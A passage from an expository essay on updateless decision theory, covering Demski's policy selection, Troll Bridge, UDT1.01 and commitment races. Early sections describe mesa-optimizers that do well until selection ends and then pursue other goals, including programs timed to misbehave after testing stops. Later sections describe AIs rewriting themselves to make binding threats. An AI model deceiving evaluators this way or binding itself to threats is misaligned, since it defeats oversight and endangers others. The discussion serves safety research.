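According to the paper, people could probably handle both difficulties for parts they design entirely themselves. The main concern it raises is the third reason, search. Nobody knows how to write a first-rate translation program by hand, so engineers write a program that searches for one. If the problem is rich enough and the search strong enough, the program it finds may itself work by searching for ways to score well on some objective. The paper calls the original search the base optimizer and such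 a program a mesa-optimizer.

The chosen program's objective can differ from the base optimizer's. The base optimizer keeps a program because it did well on the cases it checked, and a program can do well on those by pursuing something simpler that usually goes along with the real goal. In the paper's example, the base optimizer wants pizza and the program it finds enjoys kneading dough. This works as long as more kneading leads to more pizza, but a capable program in a new situation may find ways to get a lot of dough and no pizza. The paper's real-world example is evolution, which selected organisms for reproduction but produced organisms that want many other things.

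This is a difference in goals, so the dough-kneading program will still aim to knead dough even if it learns everything the base optimizer knows. That knowledge may even make it better at passing tests, because a program that understands it is being selected has a reason to do well until the selection is over and then stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

Testing is a weak defence. *Embedded Agency* considers programs that should print only 1s, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Nobody can understand the code, so a tester can only run a program and wait. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before printing a 0, and the longest such delay for programs of a given length grows with that length faster than any computable function. The tester therefore can't calculate how long to wait to be certain. Averaging the delay over all programs of that length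 doesn't help, because their number grows only exponentially, far too slowly to offset the longest delay. Allowing only fast programs doesn't help either, since a slightly longer program can print 1s for much longer before printing a 0.

This argument also applies to logical updatelessness, although *Embedded Agency* doesn't make the connection. A Monday agent with a budget of a million steps can't observe what any program does at step two million. A program could count its own steps, behave perfectly until then, and do something else for the rest of the week. The paper also warns against designs that depend on an agent outsmarting its own intelligent parts, and the Monday agent is choosing a program because that program will be able to do things the agent can't.

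The danger depends on how the Monday agent gets its program. The agent can itself write the few lines that pay in a mugging and otherwise bet on the digit, and they contain no search. The danger arises when it uses a rule that considers every possible program and runs the one that scores best, as Dai's UDT2 does. Such a rule can be proven to do well in the long run, but the proof doesn't show how the winning program works. That program may fail on rare, important inputs or exploit a flaw in the scoring. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also has the agent choose among programs, but says good policies with a legible structure would be preferable to programs picked blindly.

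A short program can start a long search. A chooser with a million steps probably can't find anything clever enough to deceive it in its own search, but the program it chooses might. An instruction such as "try every strategy you can and keep the best" takes only a few lines. The Monday agent may understand those lines perfectly and have no idea what the Friday agent's search will find.

### Commitments to impossible cases

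A Friday agent that obeys its instructions perfectly can do something terrible if the Monday agent was too ignorant when it wrote them. Demski made this point in the comments under *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had suggested using even earlier beliefs to decide how to use the early ones. Demski replied that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. He wrote that an agent that is too updateless could hand control of the AI "to entities which we don't think of as existing", while one that isn't updateless enough could miss the benefits of cooperating with distant agents who reason as it does.

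Demski didn't explain how the AI would lose control in this way, but an invented example can fill the gap. Suppose the early self has to judge whether 91 is prime and has time only to check that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. Of the 25 numbers up to 100 that pass those checks, apart from 1, 22 are prime, so it sensibly gives 91 an 88 percent chance. Suppose it also believes that if 91 is prime, there are beings who will do 1,000 units' worth of good for its goals, provided that it would devote all its resources to their goals if 91 is not prime. That would cost it 1,000 units. The deal is worth

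$$0.88 \times 1{,}000 - 0.12 \times 1{,}000 = 760$$

units, so the early self commits to it. Its successor sees at once that 91 is 7 times 13. It then spends everything it has on the projects of beings who couldn't have existed.

The AI has the same utility function as before and is doing exactly what its early self asked, though anyone watching would think it had acquired very strange goals. It would stop immediately if it chose by its current probabilities. The AI diverges from its designers, who know that 91 isn't prime, and its early self's choice diverges from the one that self would have made after one more division.

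The mathematical reading of Demski's remark is an inference. Entities that we don't think of as existing could also include inhabitants of worlds that are possible but not real, and he didn't say he meant only those of impossible worlds. His post does accept that an agent willing to pay over easier and easier calculations must take crazier possibilities seriously, which fits the mathematical reading.

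### Which dangers remain for agents that update

An agent that updates on everything would get out of the deal over 91 as soon as it did the division, losing only what it had already spent. But if it can edit its own code, it may bind itself in advance, as the causal agent does before Newcomb's problem. If it writes the deal into its code before finding the factors, it is in the same position as the updateless agent.

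Updating agents suffer most from this divergence, because updating makes a successor reconsider the counterfactual mugging. This happens whether the mugging uses an ordinary coin or a digit. An updateless agent has the problem only if it fails to bind its successor. When no predictor is involved, an ideal Bayesian agent wants its later self to use everything it learns, so the two don't conflict. Limited agents may still face the conflict, because they can't update in the ideal way.

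Overrated programs and programs with aims of their own are a problem for any agent that is part of the world it acts on, whether or not it updates, as *Embedded Agency* points out. An updating agent that finds its program disappointing on Friday can choose another on Saturday, unless the program prevents it. The Monday agent has locked its program in place so that the Friday agent will pay in the mugging, and this also stops it from replacing a program that turns out to be bad.

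Letting the Friday agent correct the Monday agent's opinion of the program, but not its opinion of the digit, would require the Monday agent to specify in advance which calculations may change the policy, including ones it has never thought of. This is because how well a program performs depends on what it outputs, and so is also partly a logical fact.

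## Selecting a policy with a briefly run logical inductor

In December 2017, Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposed a simple way to decide which calculations may influence the choice of policy, based on when they are done. The agent runs a logical inductor, the market in mathematical sentences that Garrabrant and colleagues designed, and pauses it early to choose a policy using the prices at that point. The inductor then keeps running, and the policy turns the later prices into an action. As with the limit on computation that Garrabrant had proposed, later results can affect which action the agent takes but not which policy it follows.

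### The algorithm

Suppose the agent can run its inductor for $n$ days before it has to act. It chooses its policy on a much earlier day, $f(n)$. Demski's example is $f(n) = \log n$. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that has about a million days chooses its policy on about day 20.

The number $n$ also labels the decision problem, because Demski imagines the agent facing a series of problems with more time for each one. Let $A(n)$ be its action in problem $n$, $U(n)$ the utility it gets, and $m = f(n)$ the day it chooses. The method is then

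$$\text{best}_n = \arg\max_{p \in \Pi_n} \mathbb{E}_m\big[\,U(x) \;\big|\; f(x) = m,\ \text{policy}(x) = p\,\big]$$

$$\text{policy}_n = \begin{cases} \text{a random member of } \Pi_n & \text{on exploration rounds} \\ \text{best}_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$A(n) = \text{policy}_n(\mathbb{P}_n)$$

Here $\Pi_n$ is the set of candidate policies, each a program that takes the market's prices $\mathbb{P}_n$ on day $n$ and returns an action. $\mathbb{E}_m$ is the expected value according to the prices on day $m$. The first line picks the policy with the highest expected utility given that the agent follows it. The last line runs that policy on the later prices $\mathbb{P}_n$.

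The first line mentions an unspecified problem $x$ instead of $n$ because $n$ may be too long a number for the early market to handle. On day 20, the market may not yet trade any sentences about problem 1,500,000. If the agent rounds the logarithm down, it uses day 20 for every problem from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151, so it can ask how well a policy would do on some problem in that range. Demski expects the agent to lose little by this, since the policy can look up sentences about the actual problem later. He also assumes a stronger inductor than usual, one that even traders with exponentially growing computing time can't exploit, so that the early prices are good enough for sentences that mention $m$.

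The ratings are evidential, because they depend on what the agent should expect given that it has a certain policy. Demski thinks an agent can't do much better than this. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and see how each one fares, but the agent inside can't, because it is only one of them. It can get a similar view by using its beliefs from a day when it didn't yet know which policy it would follow. Different days give different views, and Demski doesn't think any of them is the correct one.

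The ratings are meaningful only if every policy has some chance of being chosen. If the early market assigned zero probability to the agent choosing $p$, its estimate of what would happen under $p$ could be anything. The agent therefore explores by occasionally picking a policy at random. It gets the randomness from a sentence that refers to its own price, such as one that is true exactly when its price on day $m$ is below 1 cent. Any trader who could predict that the sentence would be true would buy it, raising its price and making it false. The price therefore stays near 1 cent, and the sentence is true about 1 percent of the time, in a pattern the early traders can't predict.

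*Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post that sketches the same two-stage idea, explains why the agent should be unpredictable only to its early self. Ordinary exploration shows an agent what happens when it does something nobody could foresee. This is misleading in Newcomb's problem, because the money depends on what Omega foresees. An agent that takes one box only at random moments will usually find it empty. It would learn more by exploring predictably, but if its own inductor could predict the exploration, the estimates for the other options would again be baseless. With two stages, the inductor can't predict the exploration on day $m$, but anyone who calculates for longer can. Omega can work out which policy the agent has drawn and respond to it, so the agent learns how others treat that policy.

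The set of candidates also has to grow so that it eventually includes the best policy, but it can't grow too quickly. The estimate for each policy becomes accurate over time, but if new policies are added too fast, most of the estimates on any given day will be poor, and the agent will tend to choose whichever policy it has overrated most.

Traders can correct this if they have time. Suppose the top estimate is usually 10, but the policies the agent chooses earn only 9 on average. Traders have to respond smoothly to prices, so none of them can bet on exactly the top-rated policy. But a trader can bet against every policy with an estimate above 9.5, with each bet counting only if the agent chooses that policy. The trader gains at least 0.5 on average from each bet that counts, and its trading pushes the inflated estimates down. This works only if the set grows slowly enough for a trader to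 check the leading candidates within its time limit. Demski didn't calculate the right rate, but thought it quite likely that one exists.

### Problems the method solves

The simplest test is the five-and-ten problem, in which the agent can take 5 dollars or 10. An agent that reasons about its own choices may start out believing that taking the 10 would cost it 10 dollars. It then never takes the 10 and never discovers its mistake. An agent using Demski's method will sometimes draw a policy of taking the 10, see that it gets 10 dollars, and learn to choose that policy.

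In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the method learns to pay if the market on day $f(n)$ can't compute the digit, and to refuse if it can. Demski could make the method pay on easier digits too by having $f$ grow more slowly, but he had no rule for choosing $f$.

Stuart Armstrong suggested in a comment that the agent look for muggings at the beginning and decide then how to handle each one. Demski replied that an inductor's first prices are too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging. He also doubted that information divides neatly into facts to ignore and facts to use. Choosing a policy avoids this division, because the agent decides how to react to each piece of information, and ignoring it is one possible reaction.

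Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent, needs a more careful setup. Demski lets the predictor run the inductor until day $g(n)$, which is earlier than day $n$. The predictor might fill the opaque box if it is at least 95 percent confident that the agent will take only that box. An agent that waits until day $n$ to decide takes both boxes, as before, and finds the opaque one empty.

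If $f(n)$ is sufficiently small compared with $g(n)$, the predictor has time to work out which policy the agent chose. The early market can therefore treat the contents of the box as depending on the policy, and it favours one that takes a single box. With the usual amounts of money and a 95 percent threshold, the best policy takes one box slightly more than 95 percent of the time and both boxes otherwise, which earns about 1,000,050 dollars on average. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to its confidence, an agent that takes one box with probability $q$ averages

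$$1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000\,(1-q)$$

dollars, so it should always take one box.

A comment under *Predictable Exploration* points out that an agent that relies on proofs can't copy this solution. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing, using the axioms of arithmetic plus the assumption that they are consistent, while the agent uses the axioms alone. An agent that always stopped thinking early could take one box and know that a short proof of this exists. But an agent that stops early only when that is better must also know that waiting would leave it worse off, which requires knowing that the predictor won't mistakenly fill the box for an agent that goes on to take both. To know this, the agent must verify the predictor's stronger reasoning, and by the time it can, it is probably too late for the predictor to prove what the agent will do. A logical inductor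 can learn from experience to trust a stronger proof system without verifying it, so there is probably a day on which it trusts the predictor and the predictor can still foresee its choice.

Demski's flower-planting problem shows how this can fail. A creator builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function. The creator examines the code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. Planting is bad for the agent, but never having existed would be worse. The early market will favour planting as long as it is uncertain whether the agent exists. But it seems reasonable to give the inductor the agent's code or sensor data, and then it may infer almost immediately that the agent exists. The policy of planting then seems only to reduce the agent's utility.

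In XOR blackmail, a blackmailer can predict both the agent and a rare disaster. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for money if either the disaster will happen or the agent would pay on getting the letter, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000. An evidential agent that has read the letter reasons that there is no disaster if it pays and there is one if it refuses, so it pays.

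| Policy | No disaster (99%) | Disaster (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on getting the letter | Letter arrives, lose 1,000 | No letter, lose 1,000,000 | 10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, lose nothing | Letter arrives, lose 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The policy doesn't affect how often the disaster happens, so paying only adds 990 dollars to the average loss. An agent that uses Demski's method sees this before any letter arrives and learns to refuse, even though it also reasons evidentially. Demski's setup includes a simulated copy of the agent that always receives the letter, so the blackmailer can find out how the agent would respond.

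He was less sure about the prisoner's dilemma. One plausible outcome is NicerBot, a policy that cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it assigns to the other player cooperating. Two players who exactly matched each other could get stuck at any level of cooperation, but if each adds a little, they move toward full cooperation. This isn't stable, because a player facing NicerBot does better by cooperating slightly less. *Predictable Exploration* adds that a shrewd opponent could deliberately defect against NicerBot until it learned to be even nicer.

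### Troll Bridge

Demski believed that the method fails on the Troll Bridge problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. Staying put is worth 5, crossing safely is worth 10 and an explosion is worth 0. The agent should cross on ordinary rounds and accept an occasional explosion.

An agent might refuse simply because it started with a low opinion of bridges. It would then cross only when exploring, and every explosion would confirm its opinion. But the argument that Demski presents, which he credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, leads even an optimistic agent to refuse. It uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C is true", it can also prove C. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses in round $n$, it gets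 0". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that by day $f(n)$ the inductor's list of theorems includes a proof of C.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. Either it is exploring, or its best-rated policy was to cross.
3. If $n$ is large enough, the prices on day $f(n)$ reflect the proof of C, so staying looks better than crossing. The agent must therefore be exploring.
4. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, so C is true.
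5. This shows that if there is a proof of C, then C is true. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove C.

Once the agent has proved C, it crosses only when it explores, and it gets 0 each time. C is then correct, but only because the agent believes it.

A slower $f$ doesn't avoid this. In counterfactual mugging, the digits can become harder from one problem to the next, so with a slow enough $f$ the early market can't predict them. But the argument about the bridge is the same in every round, so if $f$ keeps growing, however slowly, the early market will eventually run long enough to find it. If $f$ stops growing, the early prices stop improving, and the agent may never learn good policies for the other problems.

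*Troll Bridge*, a later and fuller account, shows that the agent's reasoning depends little on the odds. In one version, the agent gets 10 for crossing safely and loses only 0.000001 if the bridge blows up. It should cross even if it thinks an explosion is quite likely, but it doesn't, because it has convinced itself that an explosion is certain. An agent that decides directly with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

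Giving up exploration would remove this trap, but then nothing would stop an agent from convincing itself not to take the 10 dollars in the five-and-ten problem. Proof-based agents face the same choice. They use a "chicken rule", which makes an agent do anything it has proved it won't do, so that it can't reject an action merely because it has proved it will. *Troll Bridge* describes a similar troll that punishes agents for crossing because of that rule. Agents without the rule would make the five-and-ten mistake much more often than they would meet trolls, so the post doesn't recommend dropping it without a replacement.

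Demski said he hadn't checked the proof in detail. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, didn't believe it, and asked him to consider a market in which one trader starts with 90 percent of the wealth and is determined to make the agent cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to a dollar as soon as a sentence is proved, the trader would lose its influence the moment a proof against crossing appeared.

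*Passing Troll Bridge*, posted in February 2018, took up Christiano's suggestion. In it, a rich trader, the "enforcer", buys bets on a safe crossing whenever they get too cheap. Traders who bet the other way lose money, because they sell shares for about 51 cents that nearly always pay a dollar. In the usual kind of inductor, however, a proof against crossing would still defeat the enforcer. The rules limit how much a trader can lose, and a bet on a proved sentence can't lose, so some trader could bet enough to outweigh all the others. The agent would then believe the proof and not cross, as the argument from Löb's theorem requires.

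The post's solution, which its author called "horribly hacky", is to limit how many shares each trader can trade at once, based on the trader's wealth. A proof then no longer guarantees that the agent will believe what was proved, so step 3 can fail. With a rich enough enforcer, the agent seems to keep crossing. The result depends on an unproved conjecture about gamblers going broke and on the theorems appearing in a reasonably unbiased order. The altered market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders could exploit it, though the post claims it keeps all the good properties proved in the original paper.

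So Demski's claim that no growing $f$ can help is probably right for standard inductors, but not for every market that behaves almost as well. It is still odd that being slower to believe proofs improves the agent's decisions. Demski later favoured a different solution, suggesting in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that what an agent expects from a possible action doesn't have to match what it has proved about that action. The agent could then prove that crossing leads to an explosion without being forced to stay.

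### Why it isn't quite Son of X

Demski's early market chooses a program for a later, more capable agent to run, which sounds like Garrabrant's Son of X. If the candidates include every program, the two may not really differ, because a program that receives the day $n$ prices could ignore them and build its own inductor, or form its beliefs in some other way.

Demski nevertheless says that the method is "not quite just a reformulation", because the policies that do well in the problems he considered are short, run quickly and rely on the inductor for most of the reasoning. A policy only has to compare a few of the inductor's estimates to take the action with the highest expected utility. To cooperate conditionally in a prisoner's dilemma, it only has to look up the probability that the other player will cooperate and, if it needs to randomise, the price of a self-referential sentence. Demski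 suggests it would make sense to limit the policies' running time, though none of his results require this.

This partly answers the worry that a weak agent must hand control to something it doesn't understand. The later agent's extra ability is mostly in its inductor, which has no goals. Garrabrant and colleagues have proved theorems about how such inductors behave in the long run. The code that acts on the inductor's beliefs can be a few lines that the earlier agent understands. The earlier agent therefore delegates less than it would by letting a successor run any program.

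But it would still be hard for the early market to evaluate every way of using the later prices, since there are far too many functions from prices to actions. *Predictable Exploration* proposes restricting policies to functions of a few key beliefs, such as the chance that the other player will cooperate. Someone then has to choose those beliefs, which is easy in a game with two players and two moves, but harder for an agent that will face problems nobody has described yet.

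Christiano asked whether the method differs from UDT2, Dai's proposal in which an agent chooses when to stop thinking and which program to become. Demski replied that his method, unlike UDT2, is precisely defined and only mostly updateless, with $f$ setting the degree. He didn't expect it to solve any problem that UDT2 would get wrong. He later added that the difference in timing is also small, because an agent with a fixed early deadline can choose a policy of thinking longer before committing to anything.

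### Why Demski calls it a trick

Demski described policy selection as "just a dirty trick", but said it solves more problems at once than any other he knew of. The early market has to run long enough for its beliefs to become sensible but stop before it learns anything the agent would be better off not using, and the method doesn't identify that point.

The claims that it succeeds are also about the long run, and choosing early delays that success. If an inductor needs 1,000 days to form good beliefs about some kind of problem, an agent with $f(n) = \log_2 n$ won't choose well until day $2^{1000}$, or about day $10^{301}$.

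The agent also never reconsiders its policy. Updateless decision theory was attractive partly because it promised reflective stability, and Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to replace its way of deciding. His method instead chooses the policy on a fixed early day, and the later agent carries it out. The policy might be sophisticated enough to consider what better policies would do and copy them, but someone would have to examine how it does this before trusting it.

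It is hard even to say whether the agent would want to replace itself, because the method treats every problem separately. The agent in problem $n$ cares only about $U(n)$ and has no later self to disagree with. Demski sketches an extension in which one policy covers a whole series of actions. At each step $i$, it receives an observation $O_{n,i}$, which can include both sensory data and the prices of an inductor that has run for longer, and returns

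$$A(n,i) = \text{policy}_n(O_{n,i}).$$

Demski thought that a limited kind of stability could probably be proved for this version, but he didn't provide a proof. Suppose the policy could replace itself with another that runs about as quickly. It can instead use the inductor to predict what the other policy would do, and then do that, so it gains nothing from the replacement. The argument needs a limit on the policies' running time, and it leaves aside rewrites that only make the code faster and cases where Omega pays the agent to change itself. Demski and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025 with results about when agents using versions of updateless decision theory preserve their properties over time.

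### Choosing before everyone else

By June 2019, Demski had come to think there was a more basic problem than the choice of $f$. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he argues that updateless decision theory may be wrong "in spirit rather than only in detail" once an agent has to deal with logical uncertainty or other agents like itself.

Demski argues that under logical uncertainty, thinking for longer is a kind of updating, which an updateless agent is supposed to avoid. But an agent that thinks only briefly gets poor results, since logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs. It could still do well by choosing to wait, but only if it recognised how poor its early beliefs were, and nothing guarantees this either. Ideally, the early beliefs would allow for everything the agent might later work out, so that a policy chosen early would respond properly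 to later calculations. Demski said that nobody had found such beliefs.

The game of Chicken illustrates the difficulty with other agents. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. An updateless driver does well against an ordinary driver who can see its policy, because it commits to driving straight and the ordinary driver has to swerve. This advantage disappears against another updateless driver. Each wants to commit first and have the other react, so neither wants to look at the other's choice before making its own. If both commit to driving straight, they crash.

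Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A whole policy is harder to choose than a single action, but the agent has to choose it sooner and with less computing power. The agent also has to keep its reasoning simple enough for others to predict, or its commitment won't influence them. Two agents choosing policies early therefore have the same coordination problem as two agents choosing actions late, but with more options and less time.

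Demski suspected that agents need to learn from experience how others will behave. In most accounts of how players come to expect the same outcome, they play a game repeatedly, in reality or in imagination. An updateless agent gives up much of this information by choosing first. But repeated games can settle into a huge number of stable patterns, some of them very bad for everyone, and Demski knew of no good way to rule those out.

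Even some agents that appear to cooperate through pure logic may be learning in a sense. FairBot, a well-known example, is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Demski notes that the standard step-by-step method for calculating what FairBot does resembles a repeated game. In that game, FairBot cooperates until its opponent defects, then never cooperates again.

A single agent can coordinate with its later selves by choosing from an earlier point of view they all share, but separate agents can't easily do this because they have no shared earlier self. People often hold similar beliefs because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. If they each set aside what they have learned, they may be left with quite different starting beliefs and choose policies that clash. Martín Soto develops this point in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*,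 a 2024 post titled in response to Demski's. He argues that no rule for when to let actions depend on later information is right for every agent regardless of its beliefs.

One commenter thought Demski was asking too much, since no strategy for a game with several players can be best against every possible opponent. Demski agreed that there is no best player. But decision theory can at least identify the best choice for a single agent given its uncertainty, and he wanted a similarly satisfying way to think about games.

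Demski still thought that agents should be updateless about empirical facts, but he no longer thought updatelessness made sense for logical facts. He was uncomfortable treating the two so differently because he doubted that there is a clean line between them. He suggested that an agent might learn to be updateless instead of starting with a fixed prior and following it forever. Researchers would specify what such an agent should eventually get right, including the problems that updateless decision theory already solves. Demski didn't know whether this would help agents coordinate with one another.

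## When to fix the policy, and what fixing it early costs

An agent that fixes its policy early has to rely on the beliefs it has at the time, which is why Wei Dai worried about how much thinking to allow Garrabrant's chooser. If the chooser thinks too little, its probabilities may be noisy enough to cause a terrible decision, but if it thinks too much, it learns facts that weaken its position when it bargains with agents it can only reason about.

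Garrabrant didn't know the right amount of time either. He planned to leave it as an adjustable setting, the day on which the agent consults its logical inductor to choose a policy. He hoped to prove that the agent does well if that day is late enough and the problems are far enough along in a series. In the long run, the two demands stop conflicting, because an inductor that has run for a thousand days may have sensible beliefs about digits of pi in general, and there will always be digits too distant for it to compute. An agent facing a single mugging over a particular digit still wouldn't know when to stop thinking. Garrabrant said his approach wouldn't solve the problem, but might let researchers analyse what they would get if they did solve it.

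*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* turned the setting into a slowly growing deadline. In the comments, a reader asked whether a still earlier stage could decide how to use the early one. With a logarithmic deadline, an agent that chooses its policy on day 20 would use a method it had picked on day 4. A researcher who had tried adding such layers replied that each one better protects the agent from using harmful information, but also lets a very early chooser make more silly decisions. Someone still has to decide how fast the deadline grows. The researcher thought no general method could work, because an early market is chaotic for lack of information, and having that information is what makes a later market dangerous. To avoid both problems, an agent would have to know in advance which facts to learn, which is possible only if it has already thought for a long time or started with a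 lucky prior.

### Estimates the policy didn't plan for

Giving a limited agent a richer prior at the start doesn't avoid the dilemma, for reasons Appel explains in work on UDT1.01. Appel counts any data that affects the agent's actions as an observation. An observation is "plannable" if the agent can decide in advance how to respond to it, as with a forecast of rain. It is "unplanned" if the agent responds to it without having made such a plan.

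The estimates an agent uses to choose its policy are unplanned observations. To decide what to do when it is in the kitchen and not hungry, it must estimate the value of making a sandwich. To decide how to act in wartime, it may have to estimate how its conduct in wars affects the chance that one breaks out. The agent is responding to these estimates, since it would act differently if they came out differently. But its policy contains no instructions for how to respond to them, because it needed them to choose the policy.

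A richer prior doesn't remove these estimates. The agent has to calculate for a long time to find out what a rich prior implies about a complicated world, and every result is another unplanned observation. It could add the results to its policy, but each yes-or-no result would double the number of entries. Filling in those entries would take further estimates that the larger policy doesn't cover either, such as how the agent's action when one estimate is high affects its prospects in cases where that estimate is low.

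Appel concluded that an agent has to learn to be updateless. It should find out what kind of world it is in, then use that knowledge to make plans that do well across all the situations it might have faced. UDT1.01 is an attempt at a procedure for this. After each series of plannable observations, the agent looks at its current estimates of how its actions in one situation affect probabilities and payoffs in others. It then adjusts its action step by step in whichever direction looks like an improvement.

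Appel wanted such an agent never to do worse than it would by committing to an action in advance and ignoring everything it had worked out since. Under certain assumptions, UDT1.01 passes a further test: whatever mixture of methods an agent uses in a plannable situation, replacing a little of the mixture with UDT1.01 is at least as good as replacing it with any other method. Appel compared this to a meal that always improves most when the cook replaces a little of it with salt, so that the best meal is a giant cube of salt. But Appel called the assumptions "concerningly strong" and couldn't get the procedure to work with a logical inductor. The result therefore applies to agents whose beliefs are already well-behaved, and an agent that fixes its policy early can't count on having such beliefs.

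### When looking first is safe

Some information is safe to learn before choosing a policy. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (Appel, 2018) gives an example with the same stakes as Appel's mugging over a digit of pi. Omega asks for 1 dollar if the mugging bit is 0, and if it is 1, gives 2 dollars to an agent that would have paid. Before choosing a policy, the agent may look at an auxiliary bit that matches the mugging bit 75 percent of the time. Suppose the auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

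An agent that doesn't look and always pays earns, on average,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = 0.5$$

dollars. An agent that looks and sees a 1 should adopt the policy of paying, because the reward is now more likely. If it sees a 0, paying is worth $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.25$ dollars, so it should refuse. Its average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.75\times 2 - 0.25\times 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 0.625$$

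dollars, so looking first earns it an extra 12.5 cents.

This works only if Omega keeps the auxiliary bit's real value when it asks what the agent would have done on a 0. If Omega instead imagines both bits as 0, an agent that always pays still earns 50 cents on average, but one that looks at the auxiliary bit before choosing never pays, so it earns nothing. If it sees a 1, paying can't get it the reward, because Omega judges it by what it would have done after seeing a 0. If it sees a 0, the reward is too unlikely to be worth the payment.

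The general argument is the standard proof that free information can't hurt, with policies in place of actions. Let $x$ be what the agent can look at, $y$ the rest of what happens, $\sigma$ a policy for responding to $y$, and $r(\sigma, y)$ the payoff. Then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_{\sigma} E[\,r(\sigma,y)\mid x\,] \;\ge\; \max_{\sigma} \sum_x P(x)\, E[\,r(\sigma,y)\mid x\,].$$

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. Looking first can't be worse, because the agent can still pick the policy it would have picked without looking. This holds only if the payoff doesn't depend on what the agent would have done if $x$ had been different. Appel concluded that an agent should learn everything that predictors will hold fixed, then choose a policy for the rest. This carries over only loosely to mathematical facts, because the proof uses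 ordinary probabilities instead of an inductor's prices.

On this view, the amount of thinking matters only because it determines which facts the agent learns. The agent can safely calculate a digit of pi if no predictor will ask what it would have done had the digit been different. But to know this, it has to find out how the predictors work, and that may require thoughts it would have been safer to avoid.

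### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, it is dangerous to learn what the other driver has decided. Suppose a driver gets 0 for driving straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other drives straight, and −10 for a crash. Each driver wants to commit first, for instance by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their choices will tend to get into commitment races. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats, however the threat arose. Whoever commits first can therefore control much of what the others do. "First" means first in the order in which agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order of events. If Ann works out in January that Bob will throw away his steering wheel in March,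 and so decides to swerve, Bob has in effect moved first.

Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents in a race have a strong incentive to do it early. *The Commitment Races problem* describes how this could go wrong with an example in which two AIs think briefly about game theory, then rewrite themselves to resist and punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what bullying is, so when they meet years later, their commitments force them into an all-out war.

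A small disagreement about fairness is enough to cause this. Suppose agents A and B can agree on any mixture of three deals. The first gives A nothing and B 10, the second gives A 6 and B 8, and the third gives A 10 and B nothing. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome with the highest product of gains, which gives A 6 and B 8. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so each receives about 6.7. If B refuses anything below 8 and A refuses anything below 6.7, no deal is possible.

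Kokotajlo argues that even sensible agents may not wait long enough to avoid this danger. They would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each would gain by committing a little earlier, so they may commit before they are wise enough to see the problem. Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats. But an AI may be able to bind itself just by changing its code, others may find its threats easier to believe, and its victims may be unable to retaliate. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to make the threat binding. Kokotajlo himself once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he had no way to commit himself. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify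 far more work on preventing them.

Dai had described a similar race between the people who build AIs. Each builder has a reason to give its AI less time to think than would otherwise be best, because an AI that commits sooner makes its rivals take its commitments into account, rather than the reverse. If every builder does this, all the AIs will choose their policies using worse beliefs, and it may be that none gains a lead.

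One proposed remedy is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, the agent confirms or withdraws the commitment, and can make that choice depend on what others have already decided. The delay would itself create new races, as its proposer acknowledged. In a March 2026 discussion of acausal trade, a commenter suggested that agents could sign a shared contract written as a program. An agent could sign after learning about the other parties, and the contract would then choose an updateless policy for all the signatories. This would let agents form partnerships with parties their earliest selves had never heard of. But the commenter found it "strangely difficult" to say how agents could pursue their own goals while deciding what to sign.

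### Soto's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2024 case against relying on updatelessness, Martín Soto treats commitment races as part of a more general trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on a fact can respond well to that fact, but other agents may be able to exploit the response. In Chicken, a driver who reacts to the other's choice never crashes, but has to swerve for anyone who commits to going straight. Even without seeing the other car, this driver may work out what the other will do by thinking about the other's incentives. A driver who realises this may decide to commit before thinking any further.

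Suppose each driver believes there is a 5 percent chance that the other has already committed to driving straight, and that an uncommitted driver will swerve. Committing then has an expected loss of 0.5, while a cautious driver loses 1 if the other exploits it. Both drivers commit, and both lose 10. Each made the better choice according to its own beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong, and committing prevented both drivers from correcting them.

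Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and then decides what to use, others can still exploit it, because its decision will depend on what it has learned. If the decision doesn't depend on that, the agent is being updateless. Soto allows an exception when an agent knows exactly how a fact will be useful. For example, if a digit of pi could only ever help it answer a quiz question, the agent could commit to calculating the digit for the quiz and then forgetting it. But agents usually can't list every situation in which a fact might help or harm them.

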